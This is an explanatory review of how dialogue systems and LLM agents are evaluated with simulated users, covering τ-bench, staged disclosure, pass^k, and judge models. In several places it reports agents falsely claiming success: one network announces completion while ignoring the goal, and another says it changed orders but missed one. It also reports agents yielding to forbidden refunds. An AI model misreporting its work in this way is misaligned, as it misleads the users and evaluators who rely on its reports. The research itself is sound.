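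The size of the error is less clear. The following year's overview, *Multi Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9* (2021), describes the GPT-2 system as significantly better than the other teams' systems on success and on both of the crowdworkers' ratings. But the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Task-Oriented Dialogue on MultiWOZ (Human Evaluation)* lists success rates of 65.81% and 65.09% for the next two teams, so the winner's lead in success was small. Its lead was larger in ratings of how well it understood people, where it scored 4.15 out of 5 and the next two teams both scored 3.54.

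If the simulated user scored a system too low and the organisers filtered that system out, the human study could not correct the mistake, because it covered only the remaining systems and could reveal only errors in their ranking. In the ninth challenge, the organisers gave the simulated scores for reference, according to *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021).

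In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report simulated and human success rates for the same systems, which the competition overview does not. They built 16 systems for the MultiWOZ tasks and tested them with ConvLab's agenda-based simulated user. A simulated conversation counted as a success only if the system answered every request and offered something that met every constraint. They then chose five strong systems with different designs and had 100 crowdworkers talk to each one and judge whether it had completed the task.

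| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success with people (%) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80.9 | 62 | 18.9 |
| System 16 | 48.5 | 23 | 25.5 |
| System 11 | 47.7 | 23 | 24.7 |
| System 13 | 40.4 | 14 | 26.4 |
| System 6 | 27.8 | 27 | 0.8 |

Simulation overstated the success rates of four systems by 19 to 26 percentage points. System 13's rate dropped from 40.4% in simulation to 14% with people. System 6's rate barely dropped, so it ranked last in simulation but second with people. With 100 people per system, its small lead over Systems 11 and 16 could be chance, but its 13-point lead over System 13 probably isn't, although System 13 was well ahead in simulation.

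Takanobu and colleagues describe the correlation between simulated and human evaluation as moderate and consider simulation a valid substitute for people, especially early in development. Their coefficients run from 0.46 to 0.72, but each is for a single system, so they don't measure how well simulation ranks the systems. The highest is for System 6, whose rank in simulation was furthest from its rank in human evaluation. Across the five systems, Kendall's tau (adjusted for ties) is 0.32, mostly because System 1 came first by a wide margin in both evaluations. Among the other four, tau is −0.18. Simulation identified the one system that was clearly better, which is useful early in development, but it didn't help rank the others.

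Part of the overstatement probably comes from shared data. ConvLab's simulated user took its sentences from MultiWOZ, which was also used to train the systems, so its phrasing was close to what they had learned from. People worded things differently and, for example, checked that the system had really booked seven seats. Similar designs may also partly explain the competition result, since a rule-based simulated user is likely to stay within what a rule-based system can handle. This can't fully explain the result, because System 1 also relied on hand-written rules and came first with people too, though none of its four rivals was a fine-tuned GPT-2.

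### Systems whose order is known in advance

Repeating a human study for every new simulated user would be slow and expensive. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, propose a cheaper check called tester-based evaluation. They damage a good dialogue system by known amounts to make several versions whose order of quality they already know. A simulated user talks to the versions and rates them, and the evaluator checks whether the ratings match that order. Sun and colleagues call a recipe for damaging the system a tester. Once they have confirmed with people that the damage is noticeable, they can reuse the tester for any number of simulated users.

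The evaluation used three testers, each with an intact version of the dialogue system and two damaged ones. The damaged versions had a shorter memory of the conversation in the first tester, fewer search terms for lookups in the second, and fewer training dialogues in the third. In each trial, the simulated user kept the same preferences and had one conversation with each of the three versions. Each version's rating was the average of task success and the simulated user's predicted satisfaction, with ties going to the shorter conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the ratings put all three versions in the right order, so guessing would succeed one time in six (16.7%).

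Sun and colleagues designed the check alongside their own simulated user, MetaSim, which sits between the corpus-trained simulators and today's language models. It has a set of preferences that works like the agenda's goal. Before each message it searches recorded dialogues for moments that resemble the current one and uses what real users said there to choose its next act. They compared it with a simple agenda-based user, a network trained end to end and 40 human annotators:

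| What the tester limits | Versions, best to worst | Agenda (%) | End-to-end network (%) | MetaSim (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15, 3 or 1 sentences | 16.9 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 43.6 |
| Search terms | 100%, 40% or 10% | 17.3 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| Training dialogues | 100%, 10% or 1% | 19.5 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 42.5 |

On MultiWOZ, MetaSim did best of the three simulated users and nearly matched people on one tester. On a set of film recommendations and a set of Chinese customer-service chats, it scored between 17% and 21%, little better than guessing.

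The agenda-based user performed at or near chance throughout, but this is weak evidence about agenda-based users in general. Sun and colleagues built this one from the statistics of the training data, and it completed its task in only 12% of conversations with the undamaged system. When a simulated user nearly always fails, its results give little basis for distinguishing a good system from a bad one. The completion rate was 27% with ConvLab's hand-written agenda and 80% with MetaSim.

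Even people got the order right less than half the time, but each trial compares single conversations, and a good system can have a bad one. Averaged over many conversations, MetaSim's success rates put the versions in the right order in all three testers. Its success rate with the intact system was 80%, about twice people's 39.5%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. MetaSim's figure depends on whether the system recommended something that met every preference, while people said whether the system had solved their problem.

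Ranking all seven versions together is a harder test, because it compares different kinds of damage. Success rates with MetaSim and with people put 18 of the 21 pairs in the same order, for a tau of 0.71. Two of the three disagreements involve the version with 10% of its search terms. It had the lowest success rate with MetaSim, at 7.4%, but people found it slightly more successful than the version with the shortest memory and clearly more successful than the one with the least training. They were also almost as satisfied with it as with the version that kept 40% of its search terms. Sun and colleagues explain that its recommendations looked plausible, so people had trouble noticing the wrong ones.

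The method treats the order of damage as the correct ranking, but that result suggests users may rank the versions differently. A simulated user with the full list of preferences can catch a wrong recommendation that a person would accept. This helps an evaluator check whether bookings are correct, but it makes the simulated user worse at predicting what users will think. The damage is also severe, and all the versions come from one system, so passing the test is weak evidence that a simulated user can separate two good systems with different designs, such as the two winners of the eighth challenge. Sun and colleagues also tried MetaSim on three systems by other teams, and it ranked them as people did. However, the ordinary benchmark scores gave the same ranking, and a random ranking of three systems would be right one time in six.

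### What carried over to language models

Language models that write the user's messages directly have largely replaced the stack of acts and its hand-written rules. Other parts of the older designs are still in use, including the goal that the system can't see, the signal that ends the conversation and the check of whether the system met the goal. *Teaching Models new APIs* (Chen, Crook and Roller, 2021) describes an early language-model version with all three. Its simulated user received its goal as the exact database call that the assistant had to work out and make. The simulated user ended the conversation with a stop marker, and the conversation succeeded if the assistant had made that call.

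They compared four kinds of neural network, with success rates from 4% to 58%, and had people read pairs of the resulting conversations and choose the assistant they would rather use. Readers preferred the network with the higher success rate in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, they marginally preferred the weakest network to one that succeeded seven times as often. The weakest network ignored the user's goal and announced that it had completed the task, but readers couldn't see the goal. The database check was the better guide in that case, though it didn't isolate the assistant's ability. The same kind of network played both parts, so a higher score could also come from a simulated user that stated its goal more clearly.

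## Prompting a language model to play the user

To have a language model play the diner, an evaluator can replace the agenda and its update rules with a paragraph of plain English. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used this method to test agents in *τ-bench*, a benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund or a different flight. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, check whether the company's rules allow it and make the right changes in the database. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) revised and extended the design in *τ²-Bench*.

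### The hidden instruction and the first turns

The evaluator starts by writing an instruction for the simulated user, which the agent never receives. It sets out who the user is, what they want and which compromises they would accept. One customer in τ-bench wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The instruction adds that the customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". An invented instruction for the restaurant diner might read:

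> You are Priya Nair and your phone number is 555-0142. You want a table for four on Friday at seven o'clock. If seven is full, you will accept half past eight but no other time. One of your party uses a wheelchair and needs step-free access. Mention this only if the agent asks about access. You do not know which tables are upstairs. You write short messages and are in a hurry.

The instruction has to settle every choice the agent might offer, because τ-bench compares the final database with a single correct result. If it didn't mention half past eight, the model might accept that time in one run and refuse it in the next, and the same agent would pass once and fail once. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each draft with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation and revised the draft until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked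 the ones that the agent rarely or never completed. Even so, a typo or ambiguity in the user's instruction caused four of the 40 failures they examined from a GPT-4o agent. They acknowledge that using one agent to tune the instructions may have introduced a bias. For example, the instructions might cover more of the questions that GPT-4 Turbo tends to ask than of those another agent would ask.

Next, the evaluator gives the agent its database tools and a policy, which is a document of rules. The restaurant's policy might require the agent to ask about access and to read the booking back before making it. The simulated user sees only the agent's messages, not the policy or the tool calls, so it can agree to something that works against it. In one τ-bench task, the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should first get the full list of items to exchange. Instead, the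 agent offers to exchange a single item, the user accepts, and the second item can no longer be exchanged. Yao and colleagues consider this realistic and hold the agent responsible, since real customers don't know a shop's internal rules either.

The two models then take turns. With the invented instruction, the diner might open with "Hi, need a table for 4 on Friday". The agent asks for a name, a phone number and a time, and the diner replies "Priya Nair, 555-0142. 7pm". The agent searches the database and finds no tables at 7pm but two at 8.30, so it offers 8.30 and asks whether anyone needs step-free access. The diner writes "8.30 is fine. Yes, one wheelchair user". The agent picks the downstairs table, reads the booking back and makes it once the diner confirms. The diner's last message contains a stop marker, a fixed string that makes the program end the conversation and score the result.

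### Which model plays the user

The main argument for using a capable model is that it makes fewer mistakes in following its instructions. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, and Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 87.4% on a test of instructions that a program can check, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4o, and that early testers found it more literal. Being literal is useful when the model plays a diner who must not mention a wheelchair until the agent asks.

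A weaker model can do things that the evaluator never intended. In one τ-bench conversation, the simulated user accepted a lamp that the agent recommended without checking that it had the features the instruction asked for. Yao and colleagues suggest that such lapses reflect the range of skill among real users. This is only a partial defence, because the lapses come from the model's own errors and nobody chose them to match those of real customers.

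Small models cost less to run as the user, which matters most in very large experiments. Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, for about $5,000 in total. Cost is less of a constraint on ordinary benchmarks than it was. Simulating the user cost 23 cents per task in the original τ-bench and about 6 cents in τ²-bench. An evaluator may also keep an old model as the user when better ones exist, so that new results remain comparable with earlier ones.

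### How much the user reveals at once

Without guidance, the model playing the user may put the whole instruction into its first message. The general guidelines in τ²-bench tell it to reveal information gradually, waiting until the agent asks, to paraphrase the instruction, and to treat anything the instruction doesn't cover as unknown. The agent therefore has to ask the right questions, but how strictly the guidelines are followed still depends on the model. In a sample conversation from τ²-bench, the agent asks for one of three forms of identification, and the user gives both a phone number and a full name.

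The evaluator can also decide, for each task, when the simulated user reveals information. The customer with the water bottle must mention the return and the exchanges together, which tests whether the agent can keep track of several requests at once. The invented diner instead holds back one fact until the agent asks a particular question.

Laban and Hayashi enforce gradual disclosure far more strictly, by splitting an instruction into pieces and releasing them over several turns. In one task, a school maths problem, the assistant must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The remaining pieces give the reason for the snowballs, the rate at which he makes them, the target and the melting. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given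 all the pieces and the conversation so far. On each turn it picks the piece that fits best, such as one the assistant has just asked about, and rewords it to suit the conversation. It may release no more than one piece per message.

Together, the pieces contain the same information as the original instruction, so the same task can also be tested in a single message. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six kinds, including programming and summarization. Giving models the pieces in stages lowered their scores by an average of 39% relative to the original instruction. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The models tended to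 guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then stick to it. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may differ for current ones.

Laban and Hayashi don't consider these conversations representative of how people use assistants. They expect the drop to be larger with real users, because their simulated user always supplies everything the assistant needs and stays on topic. But the drop could also be smaller, because few people give facts one per message, and a person who gets a wrong answer may state the whole request again. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 with staged release. It scored 76.6 when the simulated user repeated all the pieces at the end, which recovers about half the loss. Staged release is therefore a good way to test whether a model can combine information from several turns,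 but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model fails real users.

### What persona the user gets

Ni and colleagues distinguish four kinds of simulated user by how specific they are: an average member of the public, a person with listed traits, a particular real or fictional character, and one individual reconstructed from their own history. Simulating an average user takes no extra work, while listing traits lets an evaluator check whether a system also works for people who find it difficult to use. Some evaluators take the traits from real conversations instead of inventing them.

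τ²-bench has two user personas for its technical-support tasks. The easy one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient, handles ordinary phone settings and confirms each step. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, shares information only when asked and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving the persona out doesn't seem to produce a customer of average difficulty. The comparison is rough because Barres and colleagues gave each task one persona at random, so the three groups contain different tasks. Running every task with every persona would separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the task.

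*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a commercial team's 108 test scenarios for a chat agent already in use. Each simulated user has a role, a level of knowledge, a way of communicating and one of five manners: skeptical, curious, impatient, thorough or friendly. A full evaluation cost 17 cents, so the team could run it daily.

### When the conversation ends and how often to repeat it

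In τ-bench the user decides when to stop, which makes sense because only the user knows whether the request has been met. But the user may stop too soon. If the agent writes "I'll book that for you now" and the user thanks it and sends the stop marker, the conversation ends before the agent has made the booking, and the agent fails. τ²-bench adds two more markers. One signals that the agent has transferred the user to someone else, and the other signals that the instruction doesn't contain enough information to continue. The second lets the model avoid inventing an answer and shows the evaluator which instructions need more detail.

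Evaluators also need a rule for ending conversations that make no progress. Yao and colleagues allow the agent 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. Maiorano instead sets each simulated user to give up after between two and eight turns. A generous limit lets evaluators test whether the agent can complete the task at all. If they have a sound basis for estimating how many turns a customer would tolerate, they can use a shorter limit to penalize agents that take longer.

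With staged release, the conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the user has no pieces left to reveal. This rule favours the assistant, which can make several attempts and needs only one to be right. Real users often can't tell which attempt is correct, so they might accept an earlier, wrong one.

A single run of each task is rarely enough. Suppose a booking agent never asks about access and randomly picks one of the two tables at half past eight. It will choose the downstairs table half the time, so it has an even chance of looking competent in one run. It would pass all four of four runs only one time in 16, which is why Yao and colleagues also report how often an agent passes every one of several runs. They ran each task at least three times, Barres and colleagues four times, and Laban and Hayashi ten times.

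Evaluators can reduce the variation between runs by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Yao and colleagues set it to zero for the agent but to one for the user, so that the same request would arrive in different words. Barres and colleagues set it to zero for both. Even at zero, conversations aren't repeatable, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Laban and Hayashi measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores over repeated runs of the same instruction. With the temperature at zero, the gap was 3 points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o-mini when the instruction came in one message, but still around 30 points when it was released in stages.

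### Users who can act as well as talk

In the shop and airline tasks, only the agent can change anything. Technical support is different because the customer is holding the broken phone. Barres and colleagues therefore added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated user has tools too, 15 for inspecting a mock phone and 15 for changing its settings. They describe the state of the world as

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}_{db,agent} \otimes \mathcal{S}_{db,user} \otimes \mathcal{S}_{history}$$

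where the first part is the company's database, the second is the phone and the third is the record of everything that has happened. On each turn, either the agent or the user sends a message or uses a tool. Each can inspect only its own part directly, so the agent has to ask what the phone shows.

In one task, the program switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card before the conversation starts. The simulated user is told only that the phone has no service. When the agent asks about airplane mode, the user calls a status tool and reports that it is on. The user turns it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognise, and has the user reinsert it. The signal returns, the user sends the stop marker, and the program checks that the phone is connected.

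This design also lets researchers measure how much difficulty the user adds. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than when it had to guide the user, and the rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points higher.

Barres and colleagues also checked how often the simulated user went wrong. Two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They looked for any of the user's messages or tool calls that broke the guidelines, contradicted the instruction or didn't fit the conversation. Errors counted as critical if they made the task impossible to complete, and as benign otherwise.

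| Tasks | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Shop | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the tighter constraints on the user. A shop customer has to work out what is happening from the agent's messages and apply the right part of a complicated instruction. For example, one customer wants to cancel an air purifier if the order hasn't shipped, the whole order if that isn't possible, and nothing if the refund can't go to a gift card. The telecom user has less to remember and invent because it can get the answers from the phone. The guidelines also allow the user to make only one tool call at a time, and only when the agent has asked for it, so the user shouldn't repair the phone alone.

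This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The telecom instructions are also simpler, and Barres and colleagues had not yet tried giving tools to the shop and airline users. The drop in total errors is too large to be chance, but the drop in critical errors, from six to three conversations in 50, could easily be chance. Errors here are also departures from the script, not from human behaviour. Real customers press the wrong button or say they have restarted the phone when they haven't, and a tightly constrained user is more reliable partly because it does this less often.

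Critical errors by the simulated user also limit an agent's maximum score. Even a perfect agent would have failed about 13% of those airline conversations. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Unless the simulated user's error rate has fallen substantially, its mistakes could account for much of the remaining failure.

### How developers report their results

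Sierra notes in its announcement *τ-Bench leaderboard* that AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have published τ-bench scores when releasing new models. It also complains that developers often publish results with little detail and rarely share prompts, experimental setups or inference settings. Readers may therefore not know which model played the user, or whether the developer changed the user's guidelines or the agent's policy. Sierra asks for this information on its leaderboard, and marks an entry as verified if the developer also submits the full conversations.

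Even the leaderboard lets each developer choose the user model, as long as they use the same one in all three domains. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, leaderboard entries typically use the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and developers who want comparable results should select it. The version of the test that NVIDIA distributes also lets whoever runs it choose the user model.

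Scores obtained with different user models aren't comparable because each score depends on both the agent and the user model. One simulated user may mention a detail, such as a wheelchair, without being asked, another may misread its instructions, and a third may stop before the agent has finished. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the user model shifted agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking of two good agents. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct for this, since the effect can differ between agents.

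The rest of the simulated user's setup can matter a lot in spoken tests. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, lets evaluators adjust how patient simulated callers are and how readily they interrupt. Three voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks when the callers didn't interrupt and the sound was clean, but 26% to 38% with interruptions, accents, background noise and poor connections.

Changes to the agent's prompt also affect its score. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell from 33% to 11%. Barres and colleagues rewrote the telecom policy as a step-by-step workflow and saw a slight improvement in the standard test. A developer who adds advice to the policy may be measuring something useful, but the resulting score isn't comparable to one obtained with the original policy.

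Scores are also hard to compare over time because the tasks change. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in the original τ-bench, and GPT-4.1 completed 74% in τ²-bench. Some of that gain may come from a better agent, but Barres and colleagues had also changed the simulated user from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, given it new guidelines, and revised the tasks. τ³-Bench then corrected tasks in all three domains, after an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic and others. The safest way to compare two agents is to rerun both on the same version with the same user. This is often affordable. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and user, one run of every task in τ²-bench cost about $40.

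## Scoring the simulated conversations

Suppose a booking agent tells the simulated diner "You're booked for 8.30 on Friday, with step-free access", but has reserved the upstairs table. A program that checks the restaurant's database will fail the agent. A judge model may fail it too, if the transcript includes the agent's tool calls and the judge detects the wrong table. The diner would probably give a high satisfaction rating, because the agent claimed to have booked what the diner asked for.

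The scorers disagree because they work from different evidence:

| Scorer | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | Final state of the database, sometimes with required facts in the replies | Rudeness, wasted turns and broken rules that leave no trace in the data |
| Judge model | The transcript, often with tool calls, the policy and the user's goal | Anything the transcript leaves out, and errors the judge overlooks |
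| Satisfaction rating | The visible messages and how they felt | Whether the agent did what it said it did |

An agent can pass the database check by reserving the right table, even if it asks for the phone number three times and never reads the booking back. A judge model that knows the restaurant's policy can mark the agent down for skipping the read-back, and a satisfaction rating should reflect the repeated question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes combining scorers for this reason, for example a check that the agent resolved the customer's problem, a limit of ten turns and a judge model's verdict on tone. To rank agents, an evaluator still has to decide which score counts most.

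### τ-bench's reward

Yao and colleagues score each τ-bench conversation by multiplying two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

The value of $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct result, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. Failing either check gives a reward of 0. For the customer with the water bottle, the correct database contains the return and no other change, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64", because the customer wants to know how much each option would save. The agent's other questions and lookups don't affect the reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not mean real success, since an agent could process the return without the confirmation the policy requires.

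The reward does respond to the facts it checks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed recorded τ-bench conversations through the scorer. A successful recording scored 1, and corrupting a single database change or a required answer reduced the score to 0. But an empty recording passed five of the 115 shop tasks, which require no database change and no particular answer. The problem is larger in the airline tasks, where *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38%, more than the 35% GPT-4o scored in τ-bench's original results. In one such task, the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket and the agent should refuse. Tasks like this are worth including, because an agent that gives in changes the database and fails. However, an agent that crashes at the start also passes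 them, so evaluators should probably report the do-nothing score alongside the others.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues define pass^k (read "pass hat k") as the chance that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$, that chance is $p^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded. Estimating $p^k$ as $(c/n)^k$ gives too high an answer on average, because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it.

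The solution is to consider every possible group of $k$ attempts out of the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. Any one group had a probability of $p^k$ of containing only successes, so the share of groups that do is correct on average. The evaluator then averages over the $T$ tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}$$

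If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, the estimate is $6/8 = 0.75$ for $k = 1$, $15/28 \approx 0.54$ for $k = 2$ and $15/70 \approx 0.21$ for $k = 4$. The cruder formula gives 0.56 for $k = 2$ and 0.32 for $k = 4$. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it rises with $k$. In this example it is 0.96 for $k = 2$. It suits work such as programming, where a developer can test several solutions and keep one that works.

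Two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^4 of 0.5, while one with a 50% chance of completing each task has a pass^4 of about 0.06. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) reports such a difference on 507 business workflows, scored by checks on the final state of the data. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. For 20 successes in a row, the figures were 47.5% and 17.6%, which widened the gap from 9 points to 30. If Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed on every workflow, its figure for 20 attempts would have been about 0.03%, so it must complete a large share of them almost every time.

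The simulated user's mistakes also compound over repeated trials. If its critical errors, found in 13% of τ²-bench's airline conversations, occurred at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of only $0.87^4$, or 0.57.

### When the reward is wrong

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks using conversations from 13 agents. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that more capable agents failed more often. Judge models then reviewed the conversations, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks. In nine the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated user's instruction was ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5, the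 rate at which agents pass all five attempts at a task, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing tasks that nearly every agent failed was bound to raise the average, and the implied pass^5 on the excluded tasks was under 2%. Flawed tasks are a more serious problem for ranking, because they can penalize the better agent.

A reward of 0 also covers failures as different as issuing an improper refund and failing to change a booking, and an airline would surely care which one its agent makes. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 valid tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores.

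Even in a well-designed task, the expected answer can differ from what the user needed. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer did, though the airline might have objected. Zhou and colleagues found that people who talked to a τ-bench agent themselves also often disagreed with the reward, calling 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful.

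Research on agents that use websites suggests that fixed checks tend to be too strict and judge models too lenient. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 attempts by web agents. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 56% of the attempts that experts considered successful, though 84% of the attempts they passed were successful. For each of the 12 judge models, less than 70% of the attempts it passed were successful, but most of the judges passed more than three-quarters of the successful attempts. These judges used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. The rules also vary in quality. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks and found that 15% were wrong. None of the 24 it audited from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks that checks the final state of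 the system, were wrong.

### How well a judge model ranks agents

Many teams use a low-cost test to choose between versions of an agent. Simulated customers talk to each version, a judge model scores the conversations, and the team releases the version with the higher score. GAUGE, which Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon published in September 2026, examines whether this test ranks agents in the same order as a verifiable reward. They tested 25 agent configurations, using 13 models from six providers and running nearly every model at two temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench, producing about 3,700 transcripts. The reward was based almost entirely on factual checks. In the shop tasks, a language model also checked some statements, but this changed only 4.5% of the results.

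The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal. It scored the agent from 1 to 7, giving priority to whether the agent followed policy and completed the task. Its ranking of the 25 agents correlated closely with the ranking by reward (rho = 0.94). For three other judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94. When Bodhwani and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 as the customer, Opus 4.8's correlation was 0.93, so the result doesn't depend on an Anthropic model playing the customer.

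The wide range of agents, with success rates from 28% to 87%, made it easier for the judge to pick the better one. The judge chose the worse agent in 27 of the 87 pairs whose success rates were less than 10 points apart (31%), but in only about two of the 211 pairs with wider gaps (under 1%). For pairs less than 5 points apart, the error rate was 45%, close to chance. Among the top 11 agents, no judge's ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the reward.

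The 31% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%. Some of the errors may come from the reward rather than the judge. The success rates of the strongest agents have standard errors of about 3 points each, so the reward can't reliably order two agents that are a point or two apart. Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation because different scorers got different pairs wrong. That shows that the scorers add errors of their own, but not that the reward's order is correct. Either way, the judge is a poor basis for choosing between two good agents.

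GAUGE compares its judge with a verifiable reward, not with live users. Both scored the same simulated conversations, so if the simulated customer made the task too easy for some agents, those agents would have risen in both rankings and the correlation could have stayed high. Trying a second model as the customer is only a partial check, because language models behave alike in many ways. The rho of 0.94 is good evidence that a judge can stand in for the database check across a wide range of agents. As Bodhwani and colleagues acknowledge, neither ranking has been tested against one from live customers.

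### Satisfied customers whose tasks had failed

GAUGE also includes satisfaction ratings. Three people read 150 of the conversations, without seeing the tool calls or the reward, and rated them from 1 to 7. These conversations came from a side experiment with 12 configurations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which were deliberately weakened by settings such as a tight limit on the number of steps. In 40 conversations the average rating was at least 5, which counted as satisfied. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), nearly the same as the failure rate across all 150 (57.3%).

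With only forty conversations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 73%. But across all 150 conversations, the ratings had a slightly negative correlation with success (−0.15), so the panel's satisfaction was at best a very weak sign that the agent had done its job. The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had a language model rate satisfaction while playing an ordinary shopper who sees only the visible messages. The table compares its ratings with those of the panel and of the judge that sees everything. A score of 5 or more counts as approval.

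| Scorer | Conversations scored | Failures among those it approved (%) | Failures among all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 150 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| Satisfaction model | about 3,700 | 32.7 | 40.2 |
| Judge with tool calls and policy | about 3,700 | 20.0 | 40.2 |

On the panel's conversations, Opus 4.8's ratings as the shopper had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, so they worked as a measure of satisfaction. But agreeing with people only helps to predict success if people can tell whether the task succeeded, and here they had little evidence except what the agent told them. In one conversation, a customer wanted all of their pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent found the orders, listed the options and reported that it had made the changes, but it had missed one order. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. Even the judge with access to the tool calls gave it 7.

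One of the crippled configurations stopped every conversation after six steps and never completed a task. The panel gave it an average of 4.6, higher than some of the intact versions, presumably because each message was helpful on its own.

The study's design made a gap like this more likely. The instructions told the panel to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics, and its members were reading other people's conversations. A customer who later received the wrong T-shirt would presumably change their mind. But users can also miss errors in their own conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 31 maths tutoring conversations from SimulatorArena that people had rated at least 8 out of 10, and found wrong answers in 12. In one problem, 11 players each pass to every other player three times, which makes 330 passes. The tutor confirmed a total of 165 and was rated 10 out of 10. A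 student who needs a tutor may well be unable to spot such a mistake.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring. An agent that completes the booking but annoys the diner has a fault that a database check can't detect.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge model may also favour agents built on itself or on related models from the same developer. Unlike general leniency, this can change the ranking.

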